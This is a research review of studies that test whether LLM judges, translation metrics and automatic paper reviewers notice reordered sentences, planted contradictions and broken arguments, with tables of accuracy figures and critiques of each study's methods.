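Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, measured the average surprisal of texts, where a word's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. When they shuffled all five sentences of a short story, the smallest version of GPT-2 gave the shuffled copy the higher surprisal 86% of the time. They then shuffled only the first four sentences and measured surprisal on the last one. It was higher after the shuffled sentences only 50% of the time, no better than chance, so the order of the earlier sentences gave no usable signal about the ending. On dialogues,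 the figure fell from 96% to 72%.

The second test can mislead too. Beyer and colleagues looked through the items and found that the last sentence sometimes followed sensibly from whichever sentence had ended up before it. The test also doesn't separate links between adjacent sentences from overall order, because shuffling the first four sentences puts a different one before the ending about three-quarters of the time. A model that was good at judging those links should therefore have scored above 50%. GPT-2's success on whole stories probably came from the earlier sentences, such as openings that mention "he" before the character has been introduced.

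### Damaged translations

Trained metrics for machine translation are also learned judges. Developers built most of them for single sentences, but people also use them on whole documents. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tested eight metrics on English documents that two AI systems, one strong and one weak, had translated into French, Spanish and German. The documents included news, speech, fiction and social media posts, and averaged 11.3 sentences. The researchers damaged each translation and checked whether each metric scored the undamaged version higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

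Three structural edits removed, repeated or shuffled about a fifth of a document's sentences. A fourth edit split a sentence in two at a comma, which should not affect quality.

Another group of edits was meant to leave each sentence acceptable by itself while making the document inconsistent. One replaced a repeated word with a synonym in one place, so that an economic *crise* later became a *tourmente*. Another changed half of the relevant past-tense verbs to a different past tense, and a third replaced several conjunctions with near-synonyms. GPT-4o-mini made these edits. In a manual check, 73% to 98% of the edited sentences were acceptable in isolation, depending on the edit, except for tense changes in the weaker system's translations, where 54% were. The results leave out a fourth edit, to pronouns, because too few documents had suitable ones.

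Dahan and colleagues controlled how much context a metric could use by scoring each document through a sliding window of 1, 3, 6 or 9 sentences. The window moves forward one sentence at a time, and the document's score is the average over all positions. A metric can't detect that a term or tense has changed since an earlier sentence if the window holds only one sentence, so a metric that detects inconsistency should be right about 50% of the time at that size and improve as the window grows.

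The structural edits produced the opposite pattern. Nearly all the metrics were right 90% to 100% of the time with one-sentence windows, and accuracy fell as the windows grew. With a one-sentence window, a metric compares each translated sentence with the source or reference sentence at the same position. After a shuffle, some translated sentences don't match the sentence at their position and look like bad translations, so a metric can detect the shuffle without assessing order. A nine-sentence window often contains both the misplaced sentence and its source, so only the order is wrong. The metric would then have to assess order, and its accuracy is lower.

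Dahan and colleagues attribute the drop for removed and repeated sentences to signal dilution, in which the good sentences around the damage make up most of the window's score. They add that the effect is partly an artefact of averaging. Suppose a metric averages its scores for the sentences in a window, and the damage lowers one sentence's score from 0.9 to 0.1. The window's score falls by 0.8 if it contains only that sentence, and by about 0.09 if it contains nine. But averaging alone doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because a metric passes the test whenever it scores the damaged copy lower than the original, however small the difference. With larger windows, the metrics must therefore sometimes have scored the damaged copy at least as high as the original.

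For the edits that create inconsistency, the table gives accuracy with windows of one sentence and then nine:

| Metric | Compares the translation with | Synonyms | Conjunctions | Tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | reference | 79% → 79% | 77% → 76% | 66% → 68% |
| COMET | source and reference | 64% → 56% | about 50% throughout | about 50% throughout |
| MetricX-24 | source and reference | 82%, then falling | 50% → 62% | 67% → 74% |
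| CometKiwi | source only | 38% → 58% | 34% → 50% | 32% → 52% |

BERTScore is just as accurate when it scores one sentence at a time, so its apparent success can't come from detecting inconsistency. It measures how closely a translation matches a human reference. In the synonym edits, the original word appeared in the reference 56% of the time and its replacement only 4.5% of the time. Most of the edits that changed the match therefore reduced it, and a good synonym would have lowered the score in the same way. BLEU and chrF, two untrained metrics that count overlapping words and characters, have the same weakness.

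CometKiwi, which uses no reference, preferred the damaged copy about two-thirds of the time with one-sentence windows. With nine-sentence windows, its accuracy rose to between 50% and 58%. Dahan and colleagues interpret the rise as a real but very weak use of context. Longer windows could also dilute whatever made CometKiwi prefer the edited sentences, which would move its accuracy towards 50% even if it detected no inconsistency. COMET's fall from 64% to 56% also fits this explanation. MetricX-24's gains on conjunctions and tenses fit it less well because they move away from 50%. These gains are probably the study's best evidence that a metric used context, although MetricX-24's scores also drift with length, which makes results from different window sizes harder to compare.

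The metrics also penalised the harmless edit, which split sentences by turning a comma into a full stop. With nine-sentence windows, CometKiwi scored the original above the edited copy 85% of the time, and COMET did so 89% of the time. Both metrics penalised this edit more consistently than any of the three kinds of inconsistency, so they fail both sides of the two-sided test.

The study included only one LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini with a short prompt that asked it to mark translation errors. Its accuracy on removed sentences rose from 90% with one-sentence windows to 93% with three-sentence windows, then fell to 75% with nine-sentence windows. Its accuracy on synonyms rose from 55% to 65% with three-sentence windows and then levelled off. The prompt's designers recommend a larger model, and Dahan and colleagues say that poor prompting may explain some of the decline. We can therefore conclude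 little about current LLM judges from these results.

The study may also include inconsistencies that aren't faults. Some writers vary their vocabulary on purpose, and a French editor might prefer *tourmente* to repeating *crise*. The near-chance accuracy could be partly due to edits that many readers would accept.

### How LLM judges scored damaged answers

Several studies have given damaged texts to general LLM judges, mostly models that are now old. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then damage the answers in 22 ways. Graduate students checked the damaged answers and kept those they thought deserved a lower score. The researchers also collected harmless edits, including paraphrases.

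Three kinds of damage affect structure. Coherence edits made the parts of an answer fit together less well, consistency edits changed its tone or terminology partway through, and chronology edits disrupted its chronological or logical order. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's results as a judge under three of the ten prompting methods that gave it no reference. An edit counts as caught if the judge scored the edited answer lower than the original or, when comparing the two, preferred the original in both presentation orders.

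| Prompt | Harmless edits with no effect | Coherence edits caught | Consistency edits caught | Chronology edits caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score one answer and explain | 71% | 90% | 42% | 25% |
| Score one answer with a rubric | 96% | 52% | 13% | 0% |
| Compare two answers using a criterion and rules | 72% | 92% | 19% | 3% |

Across ten methods, GPT-4-Turbo missed 8% to 51% of the coherence edits and 75% to 100% of the chronology edits. It got its best chronology result with the first prompt, lowering its score after 25% of the chronology edits, but it also changed its score after 29% of the harmless edits. The comparison is rough because the harmless edits were of a different kind and size, but it gives no evidence that the judge detected bad chronology. With the same prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 9% of the coherence edits and 75% of the chronology edits, and Claude 3 Opus missed 20%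 and 91%.

The large difference between coherence and chronology may come from how visible the damage was. The coherence category is broad and could include faults that a judge can spot in one passage, such as a sentence that makes no sense in context. A chronology edit can leave every passage readable. The difference would be consistent with a judge that relies on local cues, but the study doesn't measure how local each edit was.

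A judge may detect an edit but not penalize it, which still counts as a miss. With the third prompt, GPT-4-Turbo compared both answers directly and rated them equally good in 61 of the 71 chronology cases. It may have detected the difference in order but treated it as unimportant. A coarse scale may also have caused some misses. The rubric in the second row allowed only scores of 1 to 3, and Doddapaneni and colleagues found that the judge caught slightly more faults with a scale of 1 to 5.

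*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* tested whether LLM judges lower the score for the criterion an edit damages. The researchers applied 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 short texts, such as summaries of a few sentences, and had the judges rate each version on 11 criteria. Reordering the sentences lowered GPT-3.5's coherence ratings by an average of only 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and inserting misleading connectives such as "therefore" and "however" lowered them by 0.05. But spelling mistakes lowered the coherence ratings by 1.16 points, and scrambling words within sentences lowered them by 1.74.

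Reordering the sentences lowered GPT-3.5's fluency score by 0.17 points, about as much as its coherence score, although fluency is not supposed to depend on sentence order. GPT-4 reacted more strongly to the faults each criterion was meant to cover, but it was even worse at ignoring other faults. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. In a separate comparison on news summaries, GPT-3.5's fluency and coherence scores correlated at 0.80, while human scores correlated at 0.38. Sunkavalli's results on halo suggest that this problem may have lessened in newer judges, but that study did not use deliberately damaged texts.

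A stronger judge did detect reordering in short texts. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *DHP Benchmark*, damaged 100 summaries from each of two collections, which averaged 4.0 and 5.5 sentences. One edit shuffled either two sentences or all of them. The judge scored the original and the damaged version separately, and a statistical test then checked whether the damaged versions tended to score lower. The benchmark converts the resulting p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the edit had no effect, into a discernment score:

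D = log(p) / log(0.05)

A score of 1 corresponds to p = 0.05 and a score of 2 to p = 0.0025. The study reports the average and minimum scores over all the edits, but no separate score for reordering. On summaries of scientific articles, GPT-4-Turbo was the only judge whose minimum was at least 1, so it must have rated the reordered summaries significantly lower too.

A statistically significant fall can still be small. If reordering 100 summaries lowered their scores by 0.1 points on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.4, the p-value would be about 0.006 and the discernment score about 1.7. DHP can therefore show that a judge responds to an edit, but a high discernment score doesn't show that the response is large enough to matter when the judge scores a single text.

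*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damaged responses in five ways, including shuffling their sentences, and tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, as the judge. The judge preferred the undamaged response in 81.5% of its decisions in English and 66.0% in Swahili. These figures combine all five kinds of damage and come from only ten original responses per language, so it is unclear how well the judge detected shuffling.

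None of these studies rearranges the sections of a report of several thousand words. The judges with clear results on order date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do much better. The low scores on chronology are a reason to run the block-swapping test on newer judges, with longer texts, before relying on the scores these judges give for organisation.

### Noise from the wording of the prompt

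A fall in score is easier to interpret next to the changes that come from trivial differences in procedure, such as rewording the judge's instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of rewording on 25 judges. In one of four tasks, the judges rated the coherence of 250 news summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote instructions that differed in wording but asked for the same judgment, and gave each judge every summary under two of them. They also repeated the prompts unchanged, because a judge can give different ratings even when it reads the same prompt twice. The cost of rewording is then:

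cost = (share of equal ratings under two wordings) − (share of equal ratings under one repeated wording)

Rewording the prompt reduced the consistency of coherence ratings by 0.181 on average, meaning it changed the rating of about 18 more summaries in every 100 than repeating the same prompt did. This average excludes judges that gave the same rating less than 90% of the time when the prompt was identical. Including them makes the reduction 0.158. The reduction was much smaller for judging whether statements were true (0.057), choosing the better response (0.045) and choosing the more relevant passage (0.034).

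Judges varied widely in how consistently they rated coherence when the prompt was reworded. Claude Haiku repeated its rating for 99.8% of summaries when the prompt was identical and for 79.2% when the wording changed. Llama 3 8B fell from 100% to 66.8%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only from 90.2% to 84.0%.

These figures count changed ratings, not points. If each additional change were exactly one point, rewording would move a coherence rating by about 0.18 points on average, up or down, which is close to the 0.15-point fall in GPT-3.5's ratings after reordering. The 1.16-point fall for spelling mistakes is several times larger. This comparison is rough because some ratings may have changed by more than one point and the two studies used different judges and summaries.

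The 0.15-point fall can be real despite noise of this size. If both versions of a text get the same instructions, the effect of stricter or more lenient wording largely cancels out, and averaging over 1,000 texts can reveal a fall much smaller than the noise in one rating. But the noise does make a rating of a single text less reliable. Someone who asks for a coherence rating of one report has no undamaged copy to compare it with, and rewording the request could move the rating as much as rearranging the sentences would. A reordering test of a current judge should therefore score both versions under several wordings and report both the fall and the variation between wordings.

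## Contradictions planted in stories and documents

A planted contradiction is a better-controlled test than reordering because it doesn't disrupt the transitions between passages. To notice the reversed ridership figure in the bus report, for example, a judge has to compare page 9 with page 1.

If an edit is careless, a judge may still object to the altered sentence without having read the earlier passage it contradicts, because the sentence is clumsy or implausible on its own. One solution is to edit the earlier passage instead, so that the later sentence, which reveals the contradiction, is the same in both versions.

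### The cheeseburger-eating vegetarian

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used this design, which psychologists developed to study how people read. Mary is a vegetarian in one version of a story, while in the other nothing about her rules out eating meat. Both versions later use the same sentence to say that she orders a cheeseburger, so any difference in how a model processes that sentence must come from the earlier text.

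The study has 25 pairs of stories. Eighteen come from an experiment with human readers. The researchers wrote the other seven with Claude and revised them with feedback from psychologists. The researchers describe the stories as relatively short and simple, so the clashing passages are never far apart.

They tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two of which write out their reasoning before answering. They first measured the perplexity of the sentence that reveals the clash. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token. For all six models, this sentence had a higher perplexity in the incoherent version.

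They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to tell the two versions apart from a model's internal state at a single token. Some probes used the end of the clashing sentence and others the end of the story. They also asked the models to rate each story from 1 to 7 for coherence and, separately, for quality, using 30 variants of each prompt. In the table, 50% is chance accuracy for the probes, and each arrow goes from the coherent version's average rating to the incoherent version's.

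| Model | Probe at the clash | Probe at the end | Coherence rating | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 → 6.03 | 4.49 → 4.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 → 4.61 | 4.97 → 4.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 → 6.61 | 5.35 → 5.16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 → 5.53 | 4.71 → 4.50 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 6.17 → 5.97 | 5.15 → 5.09 |
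| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 6.17 → 5.00 | 4.06 → 3.75 |

The probes at the contradiction were right 80% to 96% of the time, yet four of the six models lowered their coherence ratings by less than 0.7 points. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest drop, at 1.86 points (the paper's text gives 1.66, which doesn't match its averages). Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether a story was coherent did not help.

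Written reasoning didn't clearly help either. The Llama 8B model trained to reason lowered its rating about as little as the ordinary Llama 8B did. Qwen3 8B lowered its rating far more than Qwen2.5 7B, but it is also a newer model, so reasoning may not be the cause. The reasoning models also reported faults that weren't there. Qwen3 8B, for example, described it as odd that a character exercised before and after his walks.

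So a model can hold information about a contradiction that barely affects the score it gives. However, the researchers gave the probes two advantages over the ratings by training them on labelled examples and applying them to the right sentence. De Langis and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may have detected unexpected events in general. Good stories contain many unexpected events, so penalising all of them would make a judge worse.

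The information may also fade as the story continues. At the end of the story, the probes were right only 60% to 68% of the time in the smaller models. A classifier reward model computes its score from this position, and its scoring layer works much like a probe. But low accuracy there doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a model can still attend to earlier tokens. De Langis and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 70B had both the best probe at the end and the best ratings, which would fit fading as the cause. The other models don't follow this pattern. Qwen2.5 72B had an equally good probe, but its ratings dropped much less. Qwen3 8B had a much weaker probe than Qwen2.5 72B and a larger drop in ratings.

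The researchers also compared 15 contradictions about character, such as Mary's, with 10 about setting, such as a man putting on old jeans for a formal restaurant. The probes were more accurate on the setting contradictions, which also raised perplexity more. They suggest this is because models have already learned how people dress for restaurants, whereas the fact that Mary is a vegetarian appears only in the story.

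The perplexity evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. In Llama 3.1 70B, average perplexity on the original stories nearly doubled for both character (from 6.3 to 11.7) and setting (from 16.0 to 31.3). In Qwen2.5 72B, the proportional rise was larger for character. The study reports that human readers show no such difference, but it compares only how long they took to read the sentence in each kind of story, not how much the contradiction slowed them down.

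The researchers needed access to internal states, so they tested no proprietary models. Current judges are much stronger and may lower their ratings more.

### Detecting, locating and scoring

The prompts in that study told the models to assess coherence. Many judges get a broader request, such as to score a report from 1 to 10. A judge can detect a contradiction (say whether the text contains one), locate it (point to the passages that clash) or score for it (give the text a lower overall score because of it). The broader request makes a big difference because by default the judge only scores, and nothing in the prompt suggests looking for a contradiction.

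*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023), an early benchmark, showed how much results depend on the task. It planted contradictions in 449 news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, and kept only edits that barely changed the document's perplexity. When asked only whether a document contradicted itself, GPT-4 answered yes for 8% of these documents. When also asked to quote the evidence after a yes, it answered yes for 39% and quoted the right sentence for 36%. When told that there was a contradiction and allowed to name five sentences, it included the right one 70% of the time, compared with 16% for random choice.

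GPT-4 could therefore find many contradictions that it didn't report when asked a plain yes-or-no question. A request for an overall score prompts a judge even less to look for them. Newer models detect more. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o flagged 79% of the contradictory documents in this collection, but it also flagged 30% of those without contradictions.

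### Results on longer texts

Most later benchmarks also test detecting or locating contradictions. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted plot holes in fairy tales, legends and other old stories. Their program picks a fact from the first act and has a language model rewrite the story as if the fact were false. It then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. Annotators confirmed that each combined story contained a contradiction.

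For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 375 documents, mostly financial and economic reports, with some non-fiction books. The models had to list every inconsistency they could find and succeeded if the list included the planted one.

| Texts | Length | Distance between clashing passages | People | Best model |
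|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Raheja and Kumar | 100 to 2,200 tokens | from the same sentence to more than four sentences | 27% located | GPT-4: 35% located |
| Sclar and colleagues, shorter stories | 731 words on average | first act to a later act | 76% of yes/no answers right | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 76% right |
| Sclar and colleagues, longer stories | 2,703 words on average | first act to a later act | not tested | o1: 61% right |
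| Lovering and colleagues | median of 35,000 tokens | short and long, varied on purpose | not tested | GPT-5: 64% found |

None of these studies tested a model newer than GPT-5, so their results don't cover current models. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested a newer one, GPT-5.5, in a system that found 71.6% of the errors planted in research papers.

Models seem to detect contradictions less well in longer texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 76% on the shorter stories to 56% on the longer ones (guessing gives 50%). GPT-5 found 87% of the inconsistencies in labour statistics reports, which averaged 10,000 tokens, but only 52% in books, which averaged 109,000. Lovering and colleagues found that, after adjusting for document and inconsistency type, each additional 10,000 tokens was associated with a drop of 2.6 percentage points for the two best models. Li, Raheja and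 Kumar found no clear effect of length, but their longest documents had only about 2,200 tokens.

One reason may be that the number of possible contradictions grows much faster than the text's length. Sclar and colleagues tried a simple program that used a small model to check every pair of sentences for a contradiction. It gave the right yes-or-no answer 53% of the time, and only 4% of the time when it also had to locate the error. A story of 40 sentences has 780 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of them would report about eight contradictions in a consistent story. Two sentences can also seem contradictory in isolation but make sense in context, for example when a character is lying.

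The task is much easier when the model is given the relevant facts. In NC-Bench's *Codex Violation Detection*, models check a passage against a supplied list of facts about the story, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98%. This suggests that much of the difficulty is working out which earlier statements matter.

More reasoning had mixed effects on the plot-hole task. OpenAI's o1 was right 71% of the time with low reasoning effort and 69% with high effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 66% without extended thinking to 73% with it. With more effort, o3-mini got better at detecting errors but worse at the combined task of detecting and locating them.

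The effect of distance is less clear. GPT-4 located 89% of the contradictions in ContraDoc whose two parts were more than four sentences apart, but only 51% of those within a single sentence. Li, Raheja and Kumar think this difference is due to the type of contradiction. Conflicting numbers were much easier to find than conflicting emotions, and the types were not equally common at every distance. A cleaner test would use the same two contradictory sentences each time and vary only the amount of text between them.

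The 64% for GPT-5 is also an imperfect measure of how well it relates distant passages, because some of the planted inconsistencies are local, such as a table whose total doesn't match its rows. And planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The best models found only 7% to 11% of the errors that analysts had found in a separate set of financial reports, mostly in long tables.

The original documents also contained contradictions. GPT-5 reported 196 other inconsistencies in 50 computational linguistics papers, and the researchers judged 136 of them to be real. A low score for an undamaged document may therefore reflect a real fault, which complicates the harmless side of the two-sided test.

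### Counting contradictions in generated stories

In 2026, researchers began using LLM judges to count contradictions in long machine-written stories. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Its checker, which runs on o4-mini, searches each story for five categories of error, compares suspicious passages in pairs, and quotes the evidence for each contradiction.

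To validate it, they planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found 13.9% or 17.1%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. But they finished all 200 stories in two days and were paid a dollar per story. If these stories were also about 8,000 words long, each writer would have had to read 800,000 words a day, so we can infer little from this comparison about what a careful reader would find.

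In this benchmark, the two passages in a contradiction about geography were 31% of the story apart on average, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. For confusions of narrative perspective, the gap was only about 5%. These averages include only the contradictions that the checker found, so they may be too low if it tends to miss distant ones.

Even a good checker seems to report too few contradictions when a story is very long. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used a judge to check stories by an early version of their writing system. The number of reported contradictions per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by another 40% between 50,000 and 100,000. Stories five times as long therefore had only about 1.8 times as many reported contradictions. Wan and Chen think this is more likely because the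 judge couldn't list every contradiction in so long a text than because the longer stories were more consistent.

To solve this, they have the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that become apparent in roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge therefore searches about the same amount of text for errors, whatever the story's length. It must still compare that text with up to 90,000 earlier words, so it may miss contradictions between distant passages.

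The counts also depend heavily on the procedure. Both studies tested an earlier story-writing system called DOME at about the same length and counted the types of error per 10,000 words. Li, Guo and colleagues report 1.0, while Wan and Chen report 6.9 or 9.6, depending on which language model DOME used. Differences between the writing models may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that absolute counts are of little use for comparing results across studies.

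Short tests can miss contradictions too. In the simulated story worlds of *When Stories Evolve* (2026), stopping after 10 steps would have missed 37% of the contradictions that appeared within 20 steps for one group of models and 56% for another. Even the best model tested in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, GPT-5.2, avoided factual conflicts in only 42% of interactive stories over 20 turns.

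### Whether a contradiction lowers the overall score

There is much less evidence on scoring, and the most direct comes from the quality ratings in the vegetarian study. They fell by only 0.06 to 0.39 points on the seven-point scale when a story contained a contradiction. Even for the three models whose coherence ratings fell by more than half a point, quality ratings fell only 21% to 31% as much. The study has no human ratings for comparison, so we don't know how much a reader would have lowered the rating.

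Wan and Chen report both contradictions and overall quality for stories of about 10,000 words, with quality scored out of 10 on criteria written for each prompt. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the stories, their system produced 30% fewer contradictions than a simpler method that keeps a running summary (6.4 against 9.2 per 10,000 words), but scored only 0.05 points higher on quality. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a method called StoryWriter produced slightly fewer contradictions than writing the whole story in one go, but scored 0.8 points lower on quality.

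DOME's stories had the most contradictions and the lowest quality with either model, so the two measures aren't unrelated. But the stories differ in many other ways, and a method that produces bad writing may also produce more contradictions. Planting contradictions in finished stories, then scoring the original and altered copies for overall quality, would be a much better test of whether contradictions lower the scores.

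Human readers may not penalise contradictions much either. In *LegalWiz* (2025), reviewers noticed the planted contradiction in only 43% of machine-generated legal documents, and they rated the documents' coherence 4.5 out of 5 on average. If both figures cover the same documents, even those in which reviewers noticed the contradiction must have averaged at least 3.8.

How often people notice contradictions affects what a reward model can learn from their preferences. In ContraDoc, people located 27% of the contradictions. Suppose the same share of readers notice the contradiction when they compare an intact text with a contradictory copy. If they all prefer the intact copy and everyone else chooses at random, the intact copy would win 63.5% of the time. List formatting had a slightly larger advantage in the Skywork preference data, where the formatted response won 65.5% of the time. The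 readers in ContraDoc were looking for contradictions, so ordinary readers would probably notice fewer.

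## Arguments whose conclusions no longer follow

A text can be free of contradictions and still reach a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. For example, a report on a bus service might recommend closing it to save money but give no costs. Research papers are useful for testing whether judges notice this because they usually state their evidence and conclusions explicitly, and people already use language models to review them.

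### Reviews of papers with damaged logic

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether automatic reviews change when a paper's conclusions stop following from its results. They model a paper as four layers, in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, which are the paper's claimed contributions. A finding is sound only if its conclusions are all sound and jointly support it, and a conclusion depends on its results in the same way. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can check most of the other links from the paper alone.

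GPT-4o-mini extracted these layers from each paper and then broke one link with one of three edits:

- A finding edit presents a correlation as a cause, reverses cause and effect, or removes a condition from a claim.
- A conclusion edit adds a claim that no experiment in the paper supports.
- A result edit weakens or reverses a result, so that the conclusion drawn from it no longer follows.

For example, one paper reported that a training method raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 5%. The conclusion edit added "an even greater improvement of 7%", which the experiments did not show. The model also adjusted related passages so that the paper still read smoothly.

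For comparison, the researchers made four kinds of neutral edits: switching sentences between active and passive voice, switching between American and British spelling, adding minor language errors, and changing the layout. The neutral edits changed slightly more text on average than the damaging ones, so a stronger reaction to the damaging edits couldn't be due to their size.

The final collection had 133 papers accepted at AI and language-processing conferences, along with 391 damaged and 540 neutral versions of them. Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 of the damaged versions and judged that the edits harmed soundness in 90.2% of them. But they agreed only weakly on this question, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

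Twelve automatic reviewers reviewed the original papers and the edited versions. Most were general models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, given either a generic prompt or a conference's reviewing guidelines. One was a system of several cooperating agents, and two were models trained on peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych compared each review of an edited version with the review of the original paper by the number of comments related to research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. Damaged logic should increase the number of comments about logic and lower both the share of positive statements and the overall score.

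None of the twelve reacted significantly more to damaged logic than to neutral edits on any of the measures. To rank them anyway, the researchers calculated a separation score for each measure and averaged the three:

z = |average change after damaging edits − average change after neutral edits| / standard deviation of the changes after neutral edits

The best automatic reviewer scored 0.126, and an artificial reviewer that was told about each flaw scored 1.702. If the changes were normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of edit, and went in the right direction, a damaged version would look worse than a neutral one about 54% of the time to the best automatic reviewer and about 89% of the time to the artificial one.

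### How much the null result rules out

Dycke and Gurevych's experiment makes a large average effect of the damage unlikely but can't rule out a small one. With 391 damaged and 540 neutral versions, a difference below about 0.13 standard deviations would not be significant, even before correcting for the number of tests. This is a rough estimate that treats all versions as independent. The data therefore support a weaker claim than Dycke and Gurevych's conclusion that automatic reviewers clearly lack the ability to reason about research logic.

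The reviews were also very noisy. Even after neutral edits, only 27% to 57% of the points made in either the old or the new review appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. The artificial reviewer avoided most of this noise because its reviews were all paraphrases of one original. Its reviews of damaged versions also included a comment about the flaw and gave a lower rating. Its overall score of 1.702 shows that the measures can register a flaw, but a real reviewer that noticed every flaw would probably score well below that.

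The three measures also don't record whether a review mentions the planted flaw. A model that always lists about five weaknesses could include the planted one in place of another, and its results on all three measures might barely change.

The flaws were also easy to overlook. A damaged version contained 2.6 edits on average, spread over a whole paper, and the prompts asked for a general review. As with the contradictions in ContraDoc, a model may miss faults that the prompt doesn't tell it to look for. We don't know how many of the flaws human reviewers would have found. The people who checked the edits saw them highlighted, so their judgments don't show that a reader would find the flaws unaided. Some edits only exaggerated a claim, for example by claiming a win over all existing models instead of certain earlier methods, and many human reviewers might not flag that.

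Still, most users of these systems request a general review. If a broken argument doesn't visibly change the review, users can't rely on the review to warn them about it, even if the model could have found the fault with a better prompt.

### Asking directly for errors

Models do find many errors when the prompt asks for them. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) put one error into each of 13 short computer science papers and asked GPT-4 to check the claims. GPT-4 found 7 of the errors, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). The survey also describes a 2024 experiment in which overclaiming and theoretical errors affected the scores in automatic reviews, in contrast to the null result above.

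Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on real errors. They collected papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint site arXiv with a note explaining what was wrong, and asked models to list up to five critical problems in each of 245 papers. A model scored a hit if two LLM judges agreed that its list contained the error described in the withdrawal note. When the models read the papers as PDFs, OpenAI's o3 had a hit rate of 48%, three other models reached 38% or 39%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 11%.

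Dycke and Gurevych cite the rate of about 40% but mistakenly attribute it to GPT-4o-mini; the model tested was o4-mini, a reasoning model. They reply that models can find many such errors by recall, as when a model spots a mistake in a standard formula because it has seen the correct version many times. Recall probably explains some of the errors found. But about half the papers were in mathematics, and the withdrawn papers include some with faulty proofs and lemmas, which a model often can't find just by remembering a formula. Neither study sorts errors by the skill needed to find them, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the results comes from the type of error and how much from the prompt.

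The hit rates also depend on which model judges what counts as a match. o3's hit rate would have been 80% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, but 50% with o3 as the only judge. *FLAWS* (2025) also notes that withdrawn papers may contain errors besides the one their authors reported. A model that found a different serious error would get no credit for it.

### Newer models

Tests from 2026 show that the strongest models now find many planted errors even when the prompt asks only for a review. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. Each copy contained at most one error in each of four categories: citations, numbers, mathematics and "general issues". General issues ranged from typos to methods that didn't match the results and abstracts that contradicted the body of the paper.

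The researchers tried a one-sentence request for a referee report and a 978-line prompt with instructions for checking a paper. The table gives the share of errors that each model's review mentioned, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

| Model | All errors, short prompt | All errors, long prompt | General issues, short prompt | General issues, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% / 63.9% | 61.3% / 81.1% | 66.7% / 68.9% | 72.7% / 84.4% |
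| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% / 43.9% | 53.3% / 72.2% | 48.8% / 66.7% | 58.1% / 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% / 11.1% | 37.3% / 51.1% | 26.7% / 28.9% | 35.6% / 57.8% |

The short prompt was about as general as the request in the earlier experiment, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned about two-thirds of the general issues when given it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the short prompt but improved greatly with the long one, so a low detection rate in an ordinary review doesn't show that a model can't find the errors. Two small models trained for reviewing, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, found less than 3% of the errors in either field. Dycke and Gurevych's null result may therefore be largely due to the models available at the time.

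GPT-5.5 didn't achieve this by making false accusations. When it reviewed undamaged copies with the short prompt, an automated check classified about 9% of its criticisms as clearly false. But it made about nine criticisms of each undamaged machine learning paper. If a damaged paper gets nine criticisms of its existing faults and one of the planted fault, the overall tone of the review may hardly change. This is another reason a model could find a flaw without affecting the measures Dycke and Gurevych used.

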